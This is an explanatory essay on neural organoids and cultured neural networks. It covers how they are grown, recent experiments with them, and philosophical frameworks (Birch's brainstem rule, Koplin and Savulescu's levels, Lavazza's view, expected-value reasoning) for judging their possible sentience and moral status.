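# Moral status and terminology for organoids, cultured neural networks and other systems whose consciousness is uncertain

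## Organoids, cultured neural networks and the question of moral status

A neural organoid is a small piece of three-dimensional tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to model part of the nervous system. Laboratories use neural organoids to study brain development and conditions such as autism and Alzheimer's disease, and to test drugs. A smaller number connect organoids to electrodes and computers and give them tasks. Others do the same with cultured neural networks, which are living neurons in a dish, usually in a flat layer.

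In animals, feeling depends on neurons, so brain organoids and cultured neural networks raise moral questions that lab-grown liver tissue does not. Could they have experiences, and if so, what would people owe them? Nobody knows for certain. People also disagree about terminology, because a name such as "mini-brain" can suggest an answer without any argument for it.

### How laboratories grow the tissue

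Researchers usually start with a little skin or blood from an adult donor and reprogram the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. This method is about twenty years old. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* recounts that human stem cells previously came from embryos, a practice that was highly controversial and tightly regulated. Some laboratories still use embryonic cells.

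To get neurons from stem cells, researchers block chemical signals that would steer the cells towards other tissues, then add growth factors. The result depends heavily on timing and dose. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes how particular signalling molecules give the young cells a position along the head-to-tail and back-to-belly axes of a developing nervous system, so that one batch becomes cortex and another becomes motor neurons.

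Flat cultures and organoids share most of these steps. The main difference, according to Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, is that researchers making an organoid gently spin the cells together early on and keep them in plates they cannot stick to, so that the cells assemble themselves into a ball. In the method that the biologist Madeline Lancaster and her team introduced in 2013, researchers then put the ball in a droplet of supporting gel and later move it to a spinning bioreactor, which improves its supply of nutrients, according to *Human Brain Organoids*. Without further steering, the tissue develops a mixture of brain regions and is called "unguided". To make a "guided" organoid, researchers add molecules on a schedule, over weeks or months, to favour one region. This does not always work. Annie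 Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which Undark visited, once tried to make a different cluster of nerve cells and got brainstem organoids.

To make a flat culture, researchers let neurons settle on a surface, often a multielectrode array, a chip whose electrodes both stimulate neurons and record their activity. Early cultures used neurons from embryonic rodents. These neurons typically live for weeks, or months at best, and every new batch means killing more animals. A computer reads the firing at the electrodes and delivers pulses through them. In a closed loop, the firing changes something, such as the position of a paddle in a video game, and the new position determines the next pulses. In an open loop, researchers read the neurons' response to the pulses, but the response doesn't affect what comes next.

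An assembloid is two or more organoids joined so that their cells form shared circuits. To make one, researchers place organoids side by side and wait for them to fuse. Sergiu Pasca's group lined up four types, representing the sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, and about 100 days later they had fused into a chain, as Stanford University (2025) reported. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* describes the chain as a model of a route by which information about pain, touch and itch reaches the brain. Another assembloid links cortex, spinal cord and muscle. When researchers stimulated the cortical end, the muscle twitched, according to *Neural organoids in research*, a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

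Kagan and colleagues rightly objected in a 2023 article to dividing neural cultures into simple flat layers and complicated balls. Some flat cultures have no pattern, while others grow inside tiny moulded structures that control which neurons can reach which, and similar devices can give a culture some depth. Balls of cells range from clumps with no particular internal layout, through organoids of one brain region, to assembloids of several. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that builds computers around cultured neurons, but the point does not depend on who makes it. Anyone who holds that complexity matters morally has to say how much of it matters, which the word "organoid" does not specify.

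Gaillard, Pence and Botbol-Baum (2025), in *Organoid Ethical Typology*, put more weight on the step from a clump to an organoid because they think new properties appear once the tissue has some of an organ's architecture and function. The two positions are compatible if architecture comes in degrees, as it seems to. Researchers are not always careful about which cultures they call organoids. The culture that Cortical Labs trained on the video game Pong was flat, but *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) calls it an organoid in one passage and a planar culture in another.

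### Size, cell numbers and age

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that organoids stop growing at about 4 millimetres across because they have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surrounding fluid, and too little reaches the deeper tissue. The figure is a rule of thumb. *An Efficient Organoid Cutting Method for Long-Term Culture and High-Throughput Analyses* reports organoids that grew to 6–8 millimetres over four to five months in small bioreactors, but the larger ones developed a core of dead cells and had to be sliced to remedy this. Diameter is therefore a poor guide to how much working tissue an organoid contains. A large organoid may be an electrically active shell around a dying centre, a pattern that *Navigating Brain Organoid Maturation* describes as common in long cultures.

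Organoids vary widely in size and cell count. Each human organoid in the Braille experiment was about half a millimetre across and held about 10,000 neurons. Paola Arlotta's group at Harvard University grows organoids the size of a peppercorn, with more than a million cells of the cerebral cortex. Each of the four parts of the Stanford assembloid began a little under 2.5 millimetres wide, with close to a million cells. The finished chain was almost a centimetre long and had nearly 4 million cells.

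A mouse's brain has roughly 68 million neurons. If every cell in the Stanford assembloid were a neuron, it would have about a seventeenth as many. A Braille organoid comes to less than a six-thousandth of the mouse's total. A human brain has about 170 billion cells of all types, more than 42,000 times as many as the assembloid, by Pasca's reckoning. None of these counts is very reliable beyond its order of magnitude. Undark describes organoids a millimetre wide as clusters of millions of cells, while Stanford University puts fewer than a million in a ball more than twice as wide. Densities vary, but probably not by that much, and some reports count only neurons while others count cells of every type.

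In August 2026 Arlotta's group published a study of organoids that had lived for more than five years, three times the previous record, and Scientific American reports that the group kept some alive for another two years. The neurons fired signals for at least two years, according to *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026), an account by NIH, the US medical research agency, which helped to fund the work. Many stages of maturation, including some that normally follow birth, happened on roughly the same schedule as in a human brain. When the researchers moved older neurons into younger organoids, the older neurons continued maturing from the stage they had reached, skipping steps that the younger neurons were still going through.

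It is less clear how far this applies to organoids in general. *Old enough to be a model?*, a January 2026 review, concludes that most recipes yield cells resembling the cortex of a second-trimester fetus. In April 2026 *Cell type-agnostic transcriptomic signatures enable uniform comparisons of neural maturation* presented a computer model that estimates the age of tissue from its gene activity. For cortical organoids in a dish, the estimate levelled off at five to six months, even when the model was also trained on data from children and adults. The Harvard cultures were unusually old and were kept in a fluid that supports neural activity, which might explain the difference. For now it seems safest to treat them as evidence of what organoids can become under favourable conditions, and to assume that the typical organoid is much less mature.

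### What recent cultures do

On 16 October 2026 the Bristol group of Liu and colleagues published the final version of its Braille study. Several headlines described organoids as reading, including that of the publisher's own announcement, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), though it put the verb in quotation marks. In the study, a robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 raised Braille letters 50 times. Software divided each recording into eight regions and converted each into electrical pulses for one of eight electrodes under an organoid. The researchers then counted how often neurons fired near each electrode in the next half second, and a standard machine-learning classifier learned to guess the letter from the eight counts. It was right about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with the combined output of three,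 compared with just under 4% for random guessing.

So the tissue passed on information about the letters, but it may not have added any. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy* reports that the same type of classifier scored 82% when it worked directly on the pulses, with no organoid involved. A single organoid therefore lost a fair amount of the signal, and three together lost roughly none. The organoids did do better than the classifier alone when the researchers added artificial noise. Three organoids also withstood noise better than one, but part of that advantage in the 2025 preprint arose because Liu and colleagues corrupted four channels in each test, which is half of one organoid's eight but only a sixth of the 24 from three. The experiment was open-loop, and Liu stated plainly that the team had not demonstrated learning.

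*Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), from UC Santa Cruz, reports short-lived learning in mouse organoids. The task was to keep a pole upright on a virtual cart by moving the cart. Stronger or weaker pulses signaled to the organoid which way the pole was leaning, and software turned the organoid's firing into a push on the cart. After each fall, the software compared the average time for the last five attempts with that for the last twenty. If the average had not improved, an algorithm chose some neurons and stimulated them as a correction. Organoids that received random corrections met the researchers' standard for success 4.5% of the time, compared with 46% for those whose corrections the algorithm chose. No corrections were given while the pole was up, so the gain must have come from some change in the tissue. After 45 minutes of rest, performance had returned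 to its starting level.

Flat cultures have gone further in some respects. Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe ran 26 cultures for more than 4,000 hours in a simulated navigation task, and also linked the Cortical Labs system to a robot dog. IBTimes UK reports that, with the best settings, the cultures outperformed a conventional learning program given the same amount of practice. This does not show an advantage on tasks in general. Cortical Labs uses the name "synthetic biological intelligence" for goal-directed information processing by cultured neurons linked to a computer.

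"Organoid intelligence" is a neighbouring research programme that aims to use neural organoids for computing and for studying learning. Its founding paper, *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, begins by comparing the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with a supercomputer of roughly the same estimated processing power, which draws 21 megawatts. The comparison leaves out the power used by the incubator, pumps and electronics that keep an organoid alive and readable. The plan is to build larger and longer-lived organoids, enrich them with the cells and genes involved in learning, and connect them to input and output devices, with ethicists and members of the public taking part from the outset. Present organoids are a long way from that, but the programme aims to add several of the features whose absence makes feeling in today's organoids seem unlikely, and Gaillard and colleagues regard it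 as a reason for more concern.

### Four terms and three questions

Consciousness here means having any subjective experience at all. A person smelling coffee is conscious, and the same person in dreamless sleep, on most accounts, is not. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pleasure of a warm bath or the pain of a stubbed toe. A creature could in principle be conscious without being sentient if it experienced colours and sounds but nothing ever pleased or hurt it. Some scientists also use "sentient" for anything that responds to sensory impressions, which is a much weaker claim.

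An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can have obligations to it. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour. Ontological status is the kind of thing an entity is. A wax apple may look identical to a real one, but it is a model rather than a fruit. For an organoid, the candidates include tissue, model, organism, machine and subject.

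These terms belong to three questions that discussions of organoids often treat as one: what the thing is, whether it feels, and what people owe it. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that organoids are not brains, because they are too small and have the wrong architecture, much as a stairwell is not a skyscraper. This answers the first question well, but it shows that organoids do not feel only if feeling requires a brain's architecture, which needs a separate argument. Likewise, someone who hears that an organoid has learned to balance a pole and concludes that it deserves protection has assumed that experience accompanies learning, which is the point in dispute.

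Knowing whether an organoid can feel would also not settle how people should treat it, though this is less obvious. Gaillard and colleagues hold that an organoid that became sentient or conscious would qualify for a certain moral status, and that people should treat a potentially sentient one on a par with other sentient beings in the laboratory, such as research animals. But scientists are allowed to experiment on research animals under rules, so most of the practical decisions would remain even if an organoid were known to feel. Some people would still have moral questions about an organoid known to feel nothing. They believe that a human embryo deserves protection as a potential person long before it could feel anything, and for the same reason they may want to know where an organoid's cells came from as well as what it can experience.

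The question of feeling is the hardest of the three because the tissue resembles a brain in some ways but not others. Its cells are brain cells, and they connect and fire as brain cells do, but it lacks most of a brain's structure and has no body or senses except what researchers attach to it. A person can say that something hurts, and an animal can limp or avoid the place where it got hurt, but an organoid can do none of these things. Even when one appears to act, as in the pole experiment, the researchers decided that a certain pattern of firing would count as a push to the left, and they could have made the same pattern count as a push to the right.

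For now, laboratories, funders and regulators have to decide how to treat organoids and cultured neural networks without knowing whether they are conscious beings that can be treated well or badly. They also have to choose what to call these systems in papers, consent forms and headlines before readers have made up their minds about them.

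## The case for precaution when feeling is possible

The argument for protecting organoids before anyone knows whether they feel starts from the premise that any being that can feel pleasure or pain matters morally for its own sake. Some neural tissue might develop that capacity. If it did, researchers could make it suffer without noticing, and could repeat the suffering in every dish grown the same way. Proof may be decades away or never come, so on this view protection should not wait for it.

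Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, starts from Jeremy Bentham's view that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Birch told the podcast 80,000 Hours that sentience is enough to make a being matter and that intelligence does not make it matter more. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, draw the line at consciousness instead, because an organoid could not suffer until it was conscious. Some philosophers accept neither line. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that the importance of consciousness to moral status is unsettled, so the first step of the argument will not persuade anyone who grounds moral status in something else.

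The evidence for the second step is weaker. A 2019 experiment by Trujillo and colleagues worried Birch most. They grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded their electrical activity every week. The organoids alternated between long silences and short bursts in which many neurons fired together. As they aged, the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them less regular. Brain activity in premature babies changes in a similar way. The researchers trained a statistical model to estimate a premature baby's age from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and then gave it the organoids' recordings. For organoids older than 25 weeks, its estimates were better than chance.

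Andrea Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, goes too far in taking this to mean that the software found no significant difference between the babies' patterns and the organoids'. A model that estimates age relies on features that change with age, and two systems can share those features while differing in almost everything else. Birch reads the result more cautiously, as a sign that organoids develop somewhat as human brains do if they grow for long enough.

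The brain has no pain receptors, but Koplin and Savulescu argue that a brain organoid might still suffer. They note that it might also grow meninges, the membranes around the brain, which do have pain receptors, and that suffering includes more than pain. An organoid might suffer from a lack of sensation, for example. Lavazza adds that people can feel phantom pain in a limb they have lost, though he admits that this may depend on having once had the limb. These arguments show only that a lack of pain receptors doesn't rule out suffering.

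The last step rests on a comparison of two mistakes. Birch argues that when people wrongly deny that a being can feel, they tend to do it terrible harm, whereas the harm from wrongly assuming that it can feel is often milder and easier to control. He opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious and put in a feeding tube without explaining it to her. After she recovered, she described how frightening and painful the treatment had been. Birch also recalls that surgeons were still operating on newborn babies without anaesthetic in the 1980s.

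Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are not convinced that this holds in general. To know which mistake tends to do more harm, one has to know how often people make each, and that depends on the science in dispute. The hospital cases also differ from organoids because Bainbridge and the babies had whole human brains. There was good reason to suspect that they could feel, and pain relief was a small burden compared with what was at stake. The cases are strong evidence that experts can be overconfident about the absence of feeling, but much weaker evidence about how likely feeling is in a few million cells.

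### Birch's framework

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) sets out a procedure for deciding what to do while the uncertainty lasts. He designed it for cases including unresponsive patients, fetuses, octopuses, insects and neural organoids.

Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence about it meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A system can qualify without being probably sentient. Birch counts crabs and adult insects as candidates.

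An "investigation priority" is not yet a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly qualify it as one, and people already affect it in ways that might call for precautions if it were a candidate. Birch puts spiders and nematode worms in this category.

Three principles say what follows:

- People should at least avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the precautions fall short of what is proportionate.
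- It is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. People will disagree about this, but they should reach a decision and not leave the matter open indefinitely.
- Informed, democratic and inclusive processes should decide what is proportionate, and should revisit the decision from time to time and whenever important new evidence appears.

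Birch gives a citizens' panel as an example of such a process. Its members would ask whether each proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

Much depends on the word "proportionate", and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that Birch leaves its meaning largely to the panels. They expect panels of humans to favour human interests and established habits, which fits poorly with a framework for protecting beings that might be harmed. They also find the second condition for candidature odd at first sight, because an omnipotent God would fail it, since nobody knows what would count as a risk to God's welfare. They conclude that candidature must depend partly on the practical question of whether we have some idea how to treat the thing.

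A crab may leave a shell in which it gets electric shocks, which gives researchers some idea of what a precaution should prevent. Organoids show no such behaviour, so it is harder to know what precautions should protect them from.

### The brainstem rule

Birch did not think the organoids of 2024 were sentience candidates, but he rejects the usual reason, that they are too small. He counts bees as candidates, and a bee has about a million neurons. Some organoids already have about that many, and researchers hope to reach ten million.

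He gives more weight to organoids being pieces of tissue. Neuroscientists have experimented on slices of cortex for many years without anyone suggesting that the slices could feel, so anyone who worries about organoids should say what makes them different. Organoids also lacked a blood supply, although laboratories were working on that. His main reason is that organoids had no brainstem.

The midbrain is the top section of the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. A network of neurons called the reticular activating system runs through the midbrain and keeps the rest of the brain awake. *When does consciousness arise?* recounts the experiments in which Moruzzi and Magoun discovered this network's role. Stimulating it in cats switched the cortex into an activated pattern, and destroying it put the animals into a coma.

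Scientists disagree about why the midbrain matters. Jaak Panksepp and Bjorn Merker hold that its mechanisms are enough for simple feelings, even without a cortex. Others locate experience in the cortex and think the brainstem only supports it, as a power cable lets a computer run a program. Both sides accept that a human brain without a working midbrain cannot sustain consciousness. Doctors rely on this when they declare a patient brain-dead and allow surgeons to remove organs, however much cortex survives. Birch argues that anyone who accepts this standard for patients should also accept it for cortical tissue in a dish.

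From this he derives his "brainstem rule". A neural organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops a functioning brainstem, or grows connections into one, and that brainstem regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The rule therefore includes organoids connected to an animal's brainstem. In one experiment, nerve fibres from an organoid grew into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract, and Birch imagines a later version with a mouse's whole brainstem.

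An artificial brainstem would count too, if it tracked bodily needs, set priorities among them and regulated arousal as a biological one does. The closed loops described earlier don't do this. For instance, the software that corrected the pole-balancing organoids tracked a virtual pole, not the tissue's needs.

Birch does not intend the rule to settle whether an organoid feels. An organoid that meets it may feel nothing, because Panksepp and Merker may be wrong, and one that fails it may still be a candidate for sentience under other theories, so it is not necessarily safe to ignore. Sleep–wake cycles are not good evidence of feeling in themselves. Nematode worms have them, and Birch agrees with those who doubt that this shows worms feel anything. He told 80,000 Hours that the cycles matter in human tissue because they suggest that the midbrain is working, which at least one serious theory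 holds is enough for feeling.

For organoids that meet the rule, Birch offers two options for public debate. One is a temporary or indefinite ban on making that type of organoid. The other is to license the research, as Britain does with research on animals. To get a licence, scientists would have to show an ethics board that the benefits justified the possible harm and that a simpler organoid would not do. Birch would like the same boards to judge animal and organoid projects, so that they could see when one might replace the other. He opposes a ban on all organoid research, partly because organoids could spare animals that almost certainly feel.

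As worded, the proposal for bans applies only once research has led to organoids that are candidates, when at least one laboratory has already made them. For artificial intelligence, Birch recommends that regulation stay ahead of the current technology and allow for where it might credibly go. The same reasoning seems to apply to organoids, particularly given what laboratories have started to grow.

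### Brainstem tissue in the laboratory

Several laboratories now grow brainstem tissue on purpose, and some have connected it to cortex. Birch's statement that organoids "entirely lack a midbrain and reticular activating system" is therefore no longer a safe generalisation.

In *Human neuromodulatory assembloids to study serotonin signaling and disease* (2026), a team at Stanford joined an organoid of the midbrain and hindbrain to a cortical one. Neurons from the midbrain-hindbrain organoid grew into the cortical one, released serotonin there and changed the activity of the cortical network. Most of the brain's serotonin-producing cells sit in the raphe nuclei, clumps of cells along the middle of the brainstem (The Transmitter, *Novel assembloid illuminates serotonin changes linked to 22q11.2 deletion*). *Serotonergic innervation and cortical progenitor regulation in human brain assembloids*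 reports that another group fused raphe organoids with cortical ones and also found serotonin release.

Tish, Birey and colleagues at Emory University produced neurons resembling those of the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that helps regulate attention and arousal (*Creating human locus coeruleus organoids*, 2025).

These are parts of the system Birch had in mind, but far from all of it. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* lists six key nuclei in the arousal system, including the locus coeruleus and one of the raphe nuclei. These nuclei work with the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the forebrain, and the system uses at least six chemical messengers, including serotonin. An organoid whose serotonin neurons alter the firing of its cortex has one of the inputs that regulate arousal in a brain, but Birch's rule requires the regulation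 itself, which shows outwardly as sleep and waking.

Some brainstem tissue has little to do with arousal. *Generation of human region-specific brain organoids with medullary spinal trigeminal nuclei* (2024) describes organoids of a nucleus at the bottom of the brainstem that relays sensory signals to the thalamus. Such tissue could matter if someone wanted to give an organoid sensations.

The hardest case may be the Johns Hopkins organoid described in Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid*. The organoid combines connected tissue from each region of the brain, including the brainstem, so asking whether a brainstem is present no longer helps in cases like this. Researchers have to find out whether that tissue does anything a brainstem does.

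By Birch's definitions, assembloids that join brainstem tissue to cortex look like investigation priorities. They don't meet the rule, but further work could plausibly produce one that does, and researchers already stimulate and alter them. Probably no single experiment will turn a collection of nuclei into a functioning brainstem, because laboratories are adding the parts separately, mostly to study particular diseases, and each addition looks small. A sensible precaution at this stage would be to record from these assembloids for long enough to notice any cycle of rest and activity, which would take little effort.

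### Koplin and Savulescu's three levels

Koplin and Savulescu offer something closer to a rulebook, in which the restrictions tighten as an organoid's possible capacities grow.

The lowest level covers organoids that could not plausibly be conscious. The ordinary rules for stem cells and human tissue are enough for these. Those rules cover matters such as the donor's consent but not the organoid's welfare, because on this view it has none.

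The second level covers organoids that are conscious or might be. Researchers could use them only if the expected benefits outweighed the possible harm and no non-conscious material would work. They would have to use as few organoids as possible, choose the type with the least capacity for suffering that the study allowed, and avoid severe long-term suffering unless a critically important purpose required it. Koplin and Savulescu adapt most of this from the ethics of animal research. They also suggest using anaesthetic where pain is possible, and even gene editing to reduce an organoid's capacity for consciousness.

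The third level is for organoids that might develop advanced mental abilities, most likely by interacting with their surroundings. Researchers would have to screen them for such abilities and meet any resulting needs, perhaps including stimulation or company. Self-awareness would matter especially, because a being with hopes for its own future loses something by dying, even painlessly. Unlike Birch, who sees no tier above sentience, Koplin and Savulescu think that moral status comes in degrees and may rise with mental sophistication.

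Koplin and Savulescu argue that experiments on a conscious being can be permissible, because absolute prohibitions on harming others without consent usually protect persons, meaning beings with capacities such as rationality, autonomy and moral agency. A conscious organoid would probably lack these capacities, as laboratory mice do, and Koplin and Savulescu see no reason to treat organoids and mice differently.

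They use the human fetus to separate the first two levels. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at around 25 weeks of pregnancy and the first perception of pain at around 30, but the uncertainty is large enough that they choose 20 weeks to be safe. An organoid that resembles a fetal brain of that age or older belongs to the second level. They treat this as a rough marker until scientists have better measures of consciousness.

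Birch thinks the marker is less safe and less useful than they suppose. Derbyshire and Bockmann have proposed treating a fetus as possibly sentient from 12 weeks, when the first known fibres from the thalamus reach the tissue just below the cortex. More fundamentally, Birch objects to using fetuses to settle the question for organoids, because both are poorly understood. Scientists can do far more research on organoids than on fetuses, so he hopes we will mainly use organoids to learn about fetuses.

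A further problem is that an organoid can match a fetus in one respect and not in others. Lavazza cites work by Pasca's group in which cortical organoids two and a half months old had gene activity like that of a fetal brain 19 to 24 weeks after conception. Pregnancy is counted from about two weeks before conception, so judged by gene activity, the organoids had already passed the 20-week line. Harvard's oldest organoids have gone through stages of maturation that normally occur after birth. Yet Koplin and Savulescu saw little risk that the organoids of 2020 were conscious.

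They probably meant resemblance in overall structure, and a ball of cortex does not have the structure of a fetal brain at any age. If so, the number of weeks has very little effect on which level an organoid falls into. A committee applying their table would first have to decide which features to compare, and that decision could move most long-lived cortical organoids from one level to the other.

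### Lavazza's stronger conclusion

Lavazza agrees with Koplin and Savulescu that organoids should get the benefit of the doubt, but he rejects their willingness to trade an organoid's interests against the benefits of research. He objects in particular to growing conscious organoids to find out how consciousness arises.

Lavazza starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. A barely sentient organoid is not a person, so the principle does not cover it. To extend it, Lavazza borrows from the philosopher Robert Audi the idea that anyone who recognises a being's pain has a reason to relieve it, and that acting on that reason treats the being as an end. The duty can therefore apply to any being that can suffer, whether or not it can reason.

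A project to study the origin of consciousness would create conscious organoids purely as instruments, and it would have to develop them to an advanced stage to be useful. Lavazza thinks this purpose makes the wrong worse. He compares a conscious organoid to a person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost completely paralysed, and says nobody would think it right to produce people in that condition to study it. In his view, even growing organoids for research on consciousness would be a violation.

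He does not want to end all biomedical research on organoids. He concedes that the research he opposes could be of great value, including to patients with disorders of consciousness who have no treatment. People in Kate Bainbridge's position might be among those who would gain most.

The capacity for pain alone is hard to use as a justification for forbidding the use of organoids purely as instruments. Mice feel pain too, and if that were enough to forbid using them this way, a great deal of animal research would have to stop. Lavazza acknowledges this and says that present practice favours the human species. The case for treating organoids differently then depends partly on their human origin, which needs its own defence. It is also unclear what the argument would forbid if researchers could use anaesthetic or gene editing to prevent an organoid from feeling pain. Lavazza could answer that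 creating a conscious being as a tool is wrong even if it never suffers, and the comparison with locked-in patients suggests that he believes this. But that is a claim about dignity, and Audi's point about pain does not support it.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Someone who doubts that any threshold can be drawn in the right place might prefer to do without one. The philosopher Jeff Sebo discusses one such approach, "the expected weight view", in *The Moral Circle*. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe it, one multiplies the probability of a harm by its size and gives the result its due weight, however small. Sebo does not commit to this over a more precautionary view, on which one treats a possible harm as if it will occur.

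Applied to organoids, the calculation would look like this:

expected harm = probability of sentience × intensity × duration × number of organoids

This example uses invented numbers and measures suffering in hours of human toothache. A project uses 10,000 organoids for 100 days (2,400 hours) each. If they are sentient, they feel something one-hundredth as bad as toothache the whole time, for a total of 240,000 toothache-hours. If the probability that they are sentient is 1 in 100, the expected harm is 2,400 toothache-hours, equivalent to one person having toothache continuously for 100 days. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 2.4 toothache-hours.

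Suppose that a precaution would prevent all of this suffering but delay a treatment, causing patients 100 toothache-hours of suffering. The precaution prevents 24 times as much harm as it causes at the higher probability, but causes about 40 times as much as it prevents at the lower one. The two cases differ only in that probability, which nobody knows how to estimate, and two well-informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. Birch says he would not give any single theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being right, and the theories differ greatly in what they imply about tissue in a dish.

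The exercise is still of some use. In this example the precaution breaks even at a probability of 1 in 2,400, so a committee would only need to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower than that. A very light precaution would be worth taking at almost any plausible probability, and a very burdensome one at almost none. But the intensity of the feeling is as hard to know as its probability. If the feeling were ten times as bad, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 24,000.

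The example also helps distinguish expected-value reasoning from stricter precaution. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary good sense, since the expected loss is 10. A strict precautionist would sometimes give up more than the expected loss, for example 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, where the expected loss is 5. In the organoid example, a probability of 1 in 5,000 gives an expected harm of 48 toothache-hours. Someone who goes by expected value would not give up 100 units to prevent it, but a strict precautionist might.

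If one organoid made to a given recipe can feel, the others probably can too. A probability of 1 in 5,000 therefore means that almost certainly none of the 10,000 organoids are suffering, with a slight chance that all of them are, rather than that two are. Some people think it reasonable to go to extra lengths to avoid the worst case. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are unsure whether Birch is one of them. They note that the case of Kate Bainbridge doesn't settle the question, because sedating her would have been right on ordinary expected-value grounds.

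### Could tiny probabilities govern everything?

If any probability above zero counts, a large enough number of doubtful beings can outweigh everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate this for insects, which number about 10 million trillion. If insects have a 10% chance of having one-millionth of a human's sentience, a panel that gave each species its fair share of seats would have about a hundred seats for insects for every seat for humans. Sebo calls the version with microbes "Pascal's bugging". A microbe is extremely unlikely to feel anything, but there are so many microbes that their interests might still come first.

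Sebo's replies are mostly practical. He says that people know little about how to help microbes, that they have to look after themselves to help anyone else, and that a surviving humanity might one day create far more happy beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think these replies only postpone the radical conclusion, and Sebo's principles still lead towards it.

This objection applies much less to organoids than to microbes, because there are fewer organoids. A one-in-a-trillion chance of sentience spread over a million organoids gives an expected total of one-millionth of a sentient organoid, which would not justify delaying a single experiment. Organoids matter much in the calculation only if their probability of sentience is appreciable. That could change if laboratories produced them on a vast scale for computing, but for now the objection is a stronger criticism of the method in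 general than of its application to organoids.

Birch avoids the problem in a different way. In his framework, something counts as "possible" only if some positive evidence points to it, not merely if nothing has ruled it out. He imagines someone who warns against using antibacterial soap on Tuesdays because it causes bacteria unbearable pain, but says that Wednesdays are fine. Nobody can prove this person wrong, but the warning deserves no weight because there is no evidence for it.

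This keeps precaution from extending all the way to microbes, but someone then has to decide which theories have enough evidence. Birch treats the midbrain theories as credible but dismisses as speculative the idea that all living things are sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why the midbrain theories are not speculative too. They suggest he could use a measurable standard, such as requiring that more than 20% of academics in the relevant fields give an idea more than a 20% chance of being true.

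A standard like that would at least be open to inspection. It would also make precautions depend on a cut-off, so a theory that barely met it would trigger the whole process and one that barely missed it would be ignored. The brainstem rule would lose its main support if the midbrain theories missed the cut-off, because those theories are what make an organoid with a working brainstem a candidate.

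### Precaution and the cost to patients

Restricting organoid research as a precaution can put people at risk. Researchers have used organoids to study the brain damage that Zika virus causes before birth, and to look for the origins of autism and schizophrenia. Koplin and Savulescu say this work is a moral imperative and that halting it would be no less alarming than the prospect of conscious organoids. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue more generally that an appeal to caution doesn't settle which error to guard against most. Caution could equally mean leaving research unrestricted until there is strong evidence that it harms something.

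The three main proposals leave most research unrestricted. Koplin and Savulescu's restrictions apply only to organoids that could plausibly be conscious, Birch's only to sentience candidates, and Lavazza's main prohibition only to the study of consciousness itself. Birch adds that scientists could do a huge amount of valuable work on simpler organoids without going near the threshold.

The calculation should also include any animals used in place of organoids. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that banning the project in the earlier example led researchers to go back to using 100 mice, each of which suffered for 50 hours, a tenth as badly as a person with toothache. That comes to 500 toothache-hours, and hardly anyone doubts that mice can feel. Using the organoids would cause less expected suffering unless their probability of sentience was above about 1 in 480. For a typical organoid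 with no brainstem, Birch's reasons for scepticism suggest that the probability is lower than that, though nobody can demonstrate it.

These replies are weakest for the research closest to Birch's threshold. The Stanford team built its serotonin assembloids to study 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, a genetic condition that carries a high risk of psychiatric illness. Assembloids grown from patients' cells handled serotonin abnormally, and a common type of antidepressant corrected the fault. Tish and colleagues made locus coeruleus organoids because that nucleus is the first part of the brain to show a characteristic protein change in Alzheimer's disease, and most of what scientists know about its role comes from rodents and from scans or post-mortem studies of people. Researchers studying these diseases cannot switch to organoids without brainstem tissue, because they need to study the brainstem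 cells. If a later version developed sleep-wake cycles, a review board would have to weigh a possible treatment for identifiable patients against suffering that might not exist.

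## The case that present organoids need no protection for their own sake

Sceptics think present organoids are so unlikely to feel anything that nobody owes them protection for their own sake, although donors, patients and laboratory animals may need it. On this view, review boards do not yet need to weigh the organoids' own interests.

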